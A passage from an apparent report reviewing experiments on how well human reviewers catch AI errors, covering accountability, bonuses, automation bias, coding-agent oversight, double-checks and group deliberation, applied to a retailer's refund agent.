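A later meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022), found no clear overall advantage for either kind of accountability. It combined nine laboratory experiments with a reported total of 1,080 participants. The tasks included forecasting, negotiating a sales contract and predicting how well job applicants would perform. On average, people did 0.09 standard deviations better under outcome accountability than under process accountability, but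 the 95% confidence interval included zero. Results varied widely between experiments, and about 96% of that variation reflected more than chance.

Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. People did 0.48 standard deviations better under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, and 0.96 standard deviations better under process accountability in the three with simple tasks. Taken at face value, this would mean the retailer should judge clerks by their method when they check whether a parcel came back within 30 days, and by their results when they decide whether a jacket was already torn.

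The split between simple and complex tasks is too weak to support such a policy. Two reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity, and under the stated rule a mean of 0 or 1 counted as low. None of the nine tasks had a mean above 1, so all of them should have counted as simple. Sharon and colleagues seem to have used the total instead, and treated tasks with 2 or 3 points out of 9 as complex. Their list of experiments also contains obvious mistakes. It shows no participants under process accountability in one experiment and gives identical group sizes for two unrelated ones, and its rows add up to 1,362 people. Results also varied widely between the experiments within each half.

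Both kinds of accountability may fail on some tasks. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither process nor outcome accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. For the refund agent, the auditor can combine the two with little extra work. She already re-decides a sample of claims, which measures outcomes, and she could ask the clerks for their reasons on a small part of that sample.

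### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

Many firms do much less than this and only inform reviewers of their duty. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a notice in a hiring task with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant played a personnel manager and used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants, first for a marketing job and then for a job running a social-care facility. They had up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

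One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job |
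|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The notice made people feel more responsible, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6 in the basic group. But it did not significantly increase their checking or the number of suitable applicants they chose. The warning about errors led people to open significantly more of the detailed pages, but it did not significantly improve their choices. People who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more diligent or able to begin with.

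This is evidence against a large effect from a notice, though it does not rule out a modest benefit. With about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups would usually detect only a difference of about half an applicant or more. Everyone did fairly well, so there was little room to improve. The third group also faced no penalty for a bad choice and answered only to researchers they would probably never meet again. A retailer can apply this result inexpensively by telling clerks what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, since a sentence about legal responsibility doesn't show them where to look.

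A reviewer can also be selective about which advice she follows. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people tended to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matched their existing stereotypes. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they designed a follow-up that repeats the experiment and randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide. The conference abstract gives the design but no results. Such selectivity matters for refunds because a clerk with an acceptable overall catch rate might still correct the agent's wrongful refusals for some groups of customers but not for others.

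### Paying people to think for themselves

Employers can also change what a careful decision is worth to the reviewer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. Working it out takes effort, so a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{\text{AI}}\ \ge\ P_{\text{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

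Here *P*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right, *P*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that the clerk would be right on her own, *λ* is the cost of her effort, *γ* is her reward for a correct answer and *β* is her penalty for a wrong one. If checking a claim takes effort that she values at 1 euro, and being right instead of wrong is worth 20 euros to her, she will accept the agent's decision even when she would be up to five percentage points more likely to get it right herself. A bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub> for each correct answer she works out herself removes this bias.

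Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 Americans, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories with the help of an AI. They chose 30 pictures so that people were better than the AI on a third of them, worse on a third and about equal on the rest. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose a category themselves. They had five minutes in total. Each of the three payment schemes covered 60 people and paid each person at most £1.80 for correct answers.

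| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for choosing it oneself | 3p, plus 6p for choosing it oneself on eligible pictures |
| Share of AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers (pictures × accuracy) | about 16.3 | about 17.0 | about 15.4 |

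Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, including on pictures where the AI did better than people. On those pictures, the share who accepted its answer fell from 73% to 52% with the targeted bonus and to 30% with the general one.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. But they also report an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally give a *t* of about 0.5, well within what chance can produce. The two figures probably disagree because the weighted tests treated the data as if they came from far more people than took part. The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on pictures where people were better than the AI, from 50% to 57%, but the same problem affects that result. The fall in reliance is large enough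 that it would be significant under an ordinary test.

People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and worked more slowly, so they produced about one fewer correct answer in the five minutes than people with no bonus. A retailer with a long queue of claims might not accept that drop in output. The general bonus had a different flaw. People who had chosen to solve a picture themselves then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. Some had no doubt reached the same answer honestly, but others admitted that they gave the AI's answer for the money.

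A refund agent that is right 98% of the time gives a clerk far fewer chances to correct it than this picture task did. Bastani and Cachon's work on contracts implies that the bonus needed to keep the clerk checking would also be much larger. Targeting applies better to refunds, but the retailer would first have to confirm that its agent is less reliable on the claims that carry the bonus.

### A test inside a company

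Nearly all this evidence comes from volunteers doing short tasks. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) is a rare workplace test, covering 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The researchers found no evidence that an accountability intervention narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and racial-minority employees. They consider it unlikely that the study was too small or that the managers had not paid attention. In a separate online experiment, wording similar to the intervention's did change people's decisions.

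The experiment shows that a form of accountability can work on hypothetical decisions and fail in a real organisation, which is a good reason to doubt that the results from flight simulators and picture tasks would carry over unchanged to a refund desk. No AI took part, so the experiment cannot show whether accountable clerks would catch more of an agent's errors. It also measured only a gap between groups. Nobody knew the correct rating for each employee, so the ratings might have become more or less accurate while the gap stayed the same.

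An earlier experiment on screening job applicants found a stronger effect. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* compared identity-blind accountability with identity-conscious accountability, which is a form of outcome accountability. Both prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants, but the identity-conscious form produced a bias against white men and made the people choosing applicants feel less trusted. If the retailer punishes clerks only for wrongful refusals, they might overcorrect in the same way and start paying claims that the agent was right to refuse.

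The retailer is better placed to run a field experiment than that company was, because an auditor can usually establish the right decision on a refund. It could randomly assign some clerks to discuss a sample of their decisions with the auditor, then compare their catch rates with those of the other clerks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 wrong decisions in each group, or more if the clerks differ much in ability. If 2% of decisions are wrong, each group would need nearly 18,000 claims, and someone would have to decide every claim again to find the errors. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues did, among decisions known to be correct would require far fewer claims.

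### How delegation changes the person who delegates

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than the one they saw. People cheated more when a machine reported for them, especially when they could give it a broad goal such as profit without telling it to lie. A manager who tells the refund agent to keep costs down could similarly lead it to wrongly refuse refunds that she would never have told it to refuse individually. This is a reason to make the agent's owner answer for the goals she sets as well as for explicit rules.

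Reviewers may feel less responsible when a system leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as a broken camera or bad weather. They saw six possible actions each time, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of these available, depending on the group. They had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

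People with a single available action felt significantly less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also made the most accurate decisions, but only because the AI always left them the correct action. Neither felt responsibility nor accuracy differed significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. People with one option could reject it, but across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering a choice in name only. At the refund desk, a screen with a large "approve" button and a long form for objections would come close to offering such a choice.

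Working with an AI can also make people feel more responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank whose loan decisions had gone wrong, for instance by discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member was at fault. They rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100. The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations) when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a person.

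Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to people's belief that an AI has little autonomy, so only the human could have acted differently. The drone study fits this explanation, since a person with only one available action could hardly have acted differently. If this explanation is right, how responsible people feel depends on how much freedom they think each party had. The bank studies all used imagined events in one industry, and the researchers did not preregister them.

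The extra responsibility might make reviewers more careful, or only make them easier to blame, as in the accidents Elish describes. Neither the drone study nor the bank studies tested whether people who feel more responsible check more carefully. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, the people who felt more responsible did not check significantly more.

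## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A person at an approval gate reduces errors only if she notices when the AI is wrong and leaves its correct decisions alone. Researchers test this by showing people AI output that contains known mistakes and recording what they change. In most experiments people missed many of the mistakes, and in some their changes made the output worse.

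### Teachers and wrong grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a deliberately wrong grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked every answer as right or wrong, so the teacher could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had.

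| Suggested grade | Supposed source | Average error left after review | Share of the 3-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Colleague | 1.38 points | 54% |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | AI | 1.58 points | 47% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | Colleague | 1.93 points | 36% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | AI | 1.81 points | 40% |

Teachers left a larger error in the harsh grade when they believed the grade came from an AI. The averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, such as subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade, although that estimate is much less precise.

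The teachers therefore showed automation bias only when the AI's grade was too harsh. The equivalent error at the refund desk is wrongly refusing a refund. If clerks behaved like these teachers, they would defer to the agent most on the errors that hurt customers.

However, the AI label explains only a small part of what the teachers missed. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, they left almost half of the error uncorrected. People's judgement seems to shift towards a suggested number whoever supplied it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

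Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to a belief that the harsh AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions. They also asked teachers about these beliefs only after the grading was done.

The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Its effect on older, less qualified or less confident teachers was small and not statistically significant. The contrast is tentative because some of the confidence intervals overlap, but it gives the retailer no reason to expect clerks who like technology to check better. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to learn how and when their own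 judgement is likely to fail.

Each teacher checked a single exercise, and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Every suggested grade was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted every suggestion would have done well, and the experiment could not measure how often teachers override correct grades.

### Overriding good and bad advice alike

Reviewers can also ignore an AI that is right, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found this among 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 other people do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose one person to hire or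 lend to from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that person had done many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

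The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when an AI's grades for two applicants were two steps apart, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Their preference for Germans over Italians remained with both. So the reviewers did not filter out the generic AI's bias, and the fair AI only partly corrected their own.

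Frequent overrides do not show that a reviewer is checking the AI's decisions carefully. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong decisions at the same rate spoils more decisions than she corrects, unless the AI is wrong at least half the time. A clerk who overturned a random 45% of the refund agent's 10,000 decisions would correct 90 of its 200 errors and spoil 4,410 correct decisions. The professionals were probably not that indiscriminate, since Gaudeul and colleagues compared fair advice with discriminatory advice, not right answers with wrong ones.

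In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, although the experiment did not test either.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a 2021 experiment at ETH Zurich that directly measured how people's changes to an estimate affected its accuracy. Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students to predict other people's maths test scores from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to accept the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

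The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them by less. A human check meant to catch serious errors should do the opposite. Students who could make adjustments nevertheless felt more confident in their predictions and were more willing to use the model. If the same happened at the refund desk, adding a reviewer could lead the retailer to trust its agent more while making the decisions worse.

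### The effort of making a correction

Reviewers sometimes accept an error because correcting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person reviewed ten figures and could accept each one or flag it as wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to type in the correct value, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

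Having to type in the value led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. The retailer can avoid this by letting a clerk flag a doubtful claim with one click and having a colleague work out the right decision. Easier flagging could also lead clerks to challenge correct decisions, so the retailer would need to measure how often they flag correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

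The bonus, which rewarded accuracy in general, had no consistent effect. The bonuses in Holstein and colleagues' picture task did reduce reliance on the AI, but they paid people specifically for working out an answer themselves. The *Harvard Data Science Review* version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that early impressions made no meaningful difference either, as people who first saw three wrong figures were not much better at checking the rest.

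Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic trait. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so their extra flags did more good than harm. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Extra flags would also help less on a task with very few errors.

### Overseeing a coding agent

Teachers, students and annotators each judged a single suggestion, but someone who supervises an agent has to judge finished work that she did not produce. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the check did not detect. The instructions explained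 that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, a catch rate of 39%. With so few tasks, the true rate for people like these could plausibly be from about 29% to 51%. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the defective code they handed in met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The retailer would therefore learn very little by asking a clerk whether she is sure.

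In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they had done something beyond the compulsory check, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check the code", would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

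Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures therefore occurred when participants were deciding what to test, before they had evidence of a problem.

Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These rates are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The catch rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so no single figure describes how well people oversee coding agents.

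After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant, and participants recognised more of the defects. This fits the professionals' request for feedback in the Joint Research Centre study. Because every participant received the results, practice may account for some of the gain.

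Dissanayake and colleagues also examined how participants did after the automatic check had failed on an earlier task. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is a hint at most. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for refund review, where at a 2% error rate a clerk sees on average 49 correct decisions for every wrong one.

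For the refund agent, a 39% catch rate would leave about 121 of the 200 errors, and review would do more harm than good if a clerk wrongly overrode more than 0.8% of correct decisions. The coding experiment gives no rate of wrong overrides to compare with this threshold. Its catch rate could also differ from that in ordinary work. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which should have kept people alert and could have raised the rate. But nobody would use the code, which could have lowered it, and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason.

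### Which cases to give to people

If reviewers miss errors and overturn correct decisions, it may be better to show them only some of the cases. Agarwal and colleagues, whose policy of automating cases where the AI is confident was discussed earlier, tested this on fact-checking in two experiments, described in the August 2026 version of their paper. About 3,500 Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI gave each statement a probability of being true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

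The best policy let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. In those cases, participants would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. Between those thresholds, participants were more accurate than the AI. For example, when the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

The first column of figures below comes from the second experiment, which used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The second column is a forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

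| Who decides | Errors per 10,000 statements, GPT-4o | Forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 3,110 | – |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 2,770 | 1,700 |
| The AI alone | 2,670 | 1,360 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 2,510 | 1,330 |

Having people decide every case produced more errors than leaving every case to the AI, and the gap is forecast to be wider for the better model. To add the forecast 340 errors, people would have to overturn at least 3.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers, and more if they also caught some of its mistakes. If they caught 60% of its mistakes, they would have to overturn about 13% of its correct answers. At that catch rate, overturning more than 9.4% adds more errors than it removes.

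GPT-5.6 Sol was probably more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

Selective review would still help slightly with the newer model, but people would have to check 1,390 statements to avoid 30 or 40 errors. At the experiment's average of about 45 seconds per statement, that is roughly half an hour of work for each error avoided, which is clearly worthwhile for a £900 refund but hardly so for a £40 one.

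Participants went wrong mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI's rating favoured neither answer. Spending less time would have been sensible if they had then followed the AI, but they often overruled it.

### Recruiters who improved on the AI

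The most encouraging result comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look at the list or skip it, then search the database for others and contact about 20 people in all.

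Kaya and Bogers divided an available woman's chance of being on the final list by an available man's, so 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations and 0.85 for those who used them and then did their own searches.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from differences between the vacancies rather than from combining people with AI. Kaya and Bogers also report this difference as 0.063, although their averages are 0.041 apart.

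A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top recommendations, 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards. So the recruiters corrected part of the software's bias, and the additional searching corrected more of it. Because nobody knew who the best candidates were, these ratios measure the balance between men and women and cannot serve as catch rates. Both researchers have ties to the subject. They list Jobindex or the IT University of Copenhagen as their employer, and Kaya works at both.

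The Danish recruiters had two advantages over the Italian and German professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters had less opportunity to favour men or women, and they could look beyond the software's suggestions. The professionals saw each applicant's gender and nationality, and had to choose one of two people.

### What successful review has in common

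Reviewers improve on an AI most reliably when they have information that the AI lacks. The ETH students had only short profiles, and their changes made the estimates worse. Fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do in the experiment, and they did better than GPT-4o on the statements where its confidence was low. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. A clerk reviewing a disputed refund is therefore more likely to help by phoning the courier than by rereading the file the agent has already processed.

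Reviewers may not act on the information they have. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right but corrected only about half of the error in the harsh grade. One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the agent's, so that they can't anchor on its number or decision. This takes longer and prevents them from skipping the easy cases.

A good check must also give a different result if the AI is wrong. For the billing program, this meant entering a charge and an equal refund. For a refund agent, it might mean comparing the delivery date in the agent's summary with the one in the courier's record. The coding experiment suggests that most reviewers need help devising such checks, so the retailer can write them into the clerk's instructions for each common type of claim.

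The AI made errors far more often in these experiments than it would at the refund desk. It was wrong every time in the teachers' experiment, in two-thirds of the coding tasks and on about 27% of the fact-checkers' statements, compared with 2% of refund claims. People who find a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep looking, so the reviewers in these experiments probably caught a larger share of errors than a clerk would over a week of ordinary claims.

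Sending the reviewer only the claims about damaged goods, which had an 18% error rate in the earlier example, would make her working conditions more like those in the experiments. If she caught 39% of the errors, she would fix more errors than she introduced as long as she wrongly overrode fewer than about 8.6% of the correct decisions. If she reviewed every claim, that limit would be 0.8%.

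## Trials of second reviewers and group decisions

In experiments, people often check less when they know that someone else is checking the same thing, so adding reviewers may catch fewer of an AI's errors than the earlier calculation suggests. In that calculation, three clerks who voted independently left 73 wrong decisions, compared with 178 for one clerk, but it assumed that each clerk would work as hard as she would alone.

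### Two people watching one system

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Along with two other tasks, they monitored an automated system that made 144 diagnoses, each of which they could verify by opening two pieces of raw data. Some participants worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next desk was watching the same system, that both of them were responsible for it, and that only their joint result would count.

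People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap widened over the session. Psychologists call this reduced effort on shared tasks social loafing.

Together, the two partners checked 125 diagnoses. If both had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen which ones independently, they would have covered about 137. The pairs' advantage over one person was not statistically significant, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a real gain of that size. The automation never failed, so the experiment counted checks rather than errors found.

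Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested how well people find an automated system's failures, and also tested a remedy. In two experiments, people cross-checked the system either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's.

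In other pairs, each member expected feedback on their own performance. They each checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so having two people became an advantage. This is some of the most useful evidence for the refund desk, because the only change was that people expected individual feedback. The retailer could tell each clerk in advance that she will see her own catch rate every month.

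If each clerk's catch rate fell by 25%, from 60% to 45%, a voting panel of three independent clerks would still do better than one diligent clerk. The panel would lose that advantage only if each clerk's rate fell to about 22%.

### Checking after someone else

Firms often have one person check after another, as when a supervisor signs off a clerk's work. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this with people who took turns checking the quality of chemical products. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) attribute this to the second checkers knowing the first's record, which made extra effort seem hardly worthwhile. If they are right, a firm should hide the first checker's verdict and track record from the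 second.

One experiment replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and others after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

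The two groups uncovered almost the same area of each board, and neither rushed the search. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot moved the mouse as carefully as the others but paid less attention to what they saw. The robot's red marks may also have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects. A retailer that monitored how long its clerks kept a file open would not notice such a difference.

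### Double-checks in working organisations

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare. Two were about aviation, three about chemical manufacturing, and four about proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Most of the studies were only of fair quality. Some are probably the experiments by Cymek and her colleagues, so the review is not entirely independent evidence.

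In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains in a 32-minute rail control simulation. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse information. The experiment compared two kinds of double-check, so it doesn't show whether either is more accurate than one careful person.

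Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, observers found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A log of both nurses' signatures would therefore have shown high compliance without revealing that few checks were independent.

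*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that some nurses treated the second check as a formality because they were short of staff and time, and because they knew the patients and the medicines. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". A clerk confirming her hundredth ordinary refund of the day could easily reason the same way.

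Some hospital evidence does favour double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but it takes more than 1,100 second checks to avoid one error, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. An audit of hospital errors, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, also linked double-checking to lower odds of harm. The audit was observational, so other differences between the cases may explain the link.

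### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

A second reviewer can also discuss the case with the first. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this arrangement on predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial system that several American states have used. They earned 40 cents for each correct answer. After a practice round with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed six cases in a chatroom until they agreed.

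| | One person | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Decisions that matched the AI's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong AI predictions corrected (catch rate) | 47% | 32% |
| Correct AI predictions changed (wrong override rate) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy for Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy for white defendants | about 62% | 58.7% |

Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but groups followed the AI significantly more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These two effects almost cancelled out because the AI was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool. At the rates in the table, groups would make fewer errors than individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time, although they would catch fewer of its mistakes. But those rates might change if people knew the AI was more accurate.

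In the chat logs, many groups opened with the AI's prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements. One participant asked, "should we go with the machine?" Groups may have deferred to the AI because everyone had to agree, which gave them a reason to look for a tiebreaker, and the AI's answer was already on the screen. Groups whose members' earlier predictions differed more relied less on the AI but were no more accurate.

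Groups were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. This is encouraging but tentative, because it was the only significant result among the three main measures of fairness and would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing all three. Groups were no less likely than individuals to predict that Black defendants would reoffend more often than white ones.

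Afterwards, participants learned which decisions had been right and divided the credit or blame among themselves, the AI and any teammates. When a decision was right, group members gave themselves less credit and the AI more credit than individuals did. When it was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the AI.

That result is weaker evidence against the worry that groups dilute responsibility than it seems, because the measure could not have detected the most obvious kind of dilution. Chiang and colleagues divided each person's share of the blame by an equal share, which was a half for someone working with the AI alone and a third for someone who also had one or more teammates. A person who accepts half the blame when working alone with the AI and a third in a group therefore counts as equally willing to take it. Participants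 also assigned blame after the event, so we can't tell from their answers whether group members felt less need to be careful beforehand.

A smaller study found that groups resisted bad advice better than individuals did. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six groups of four, although some of their figures imply seven groups. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone, then received an answer and an explanation from a simulated AI, which was right on 13 of the 19. Some groups discussed the puzzle before they saw the AI's answer, and others only afterwards.

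Individuals got 69% of their final answers right, barely more than the AI's 68%. Groups that saw the AI's answer before talking got 79% right, and groups that talked before seeing it got 75%. Groups were also less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. There were few groups, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

In the groups that talked first, a vote weighted by each member's confidence would have produced 38 errors in 76 answers. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the AI's advice then reduced them to 19. The AI's advice thus helped more than the discussion, even though these groups had only a minute to consider it.

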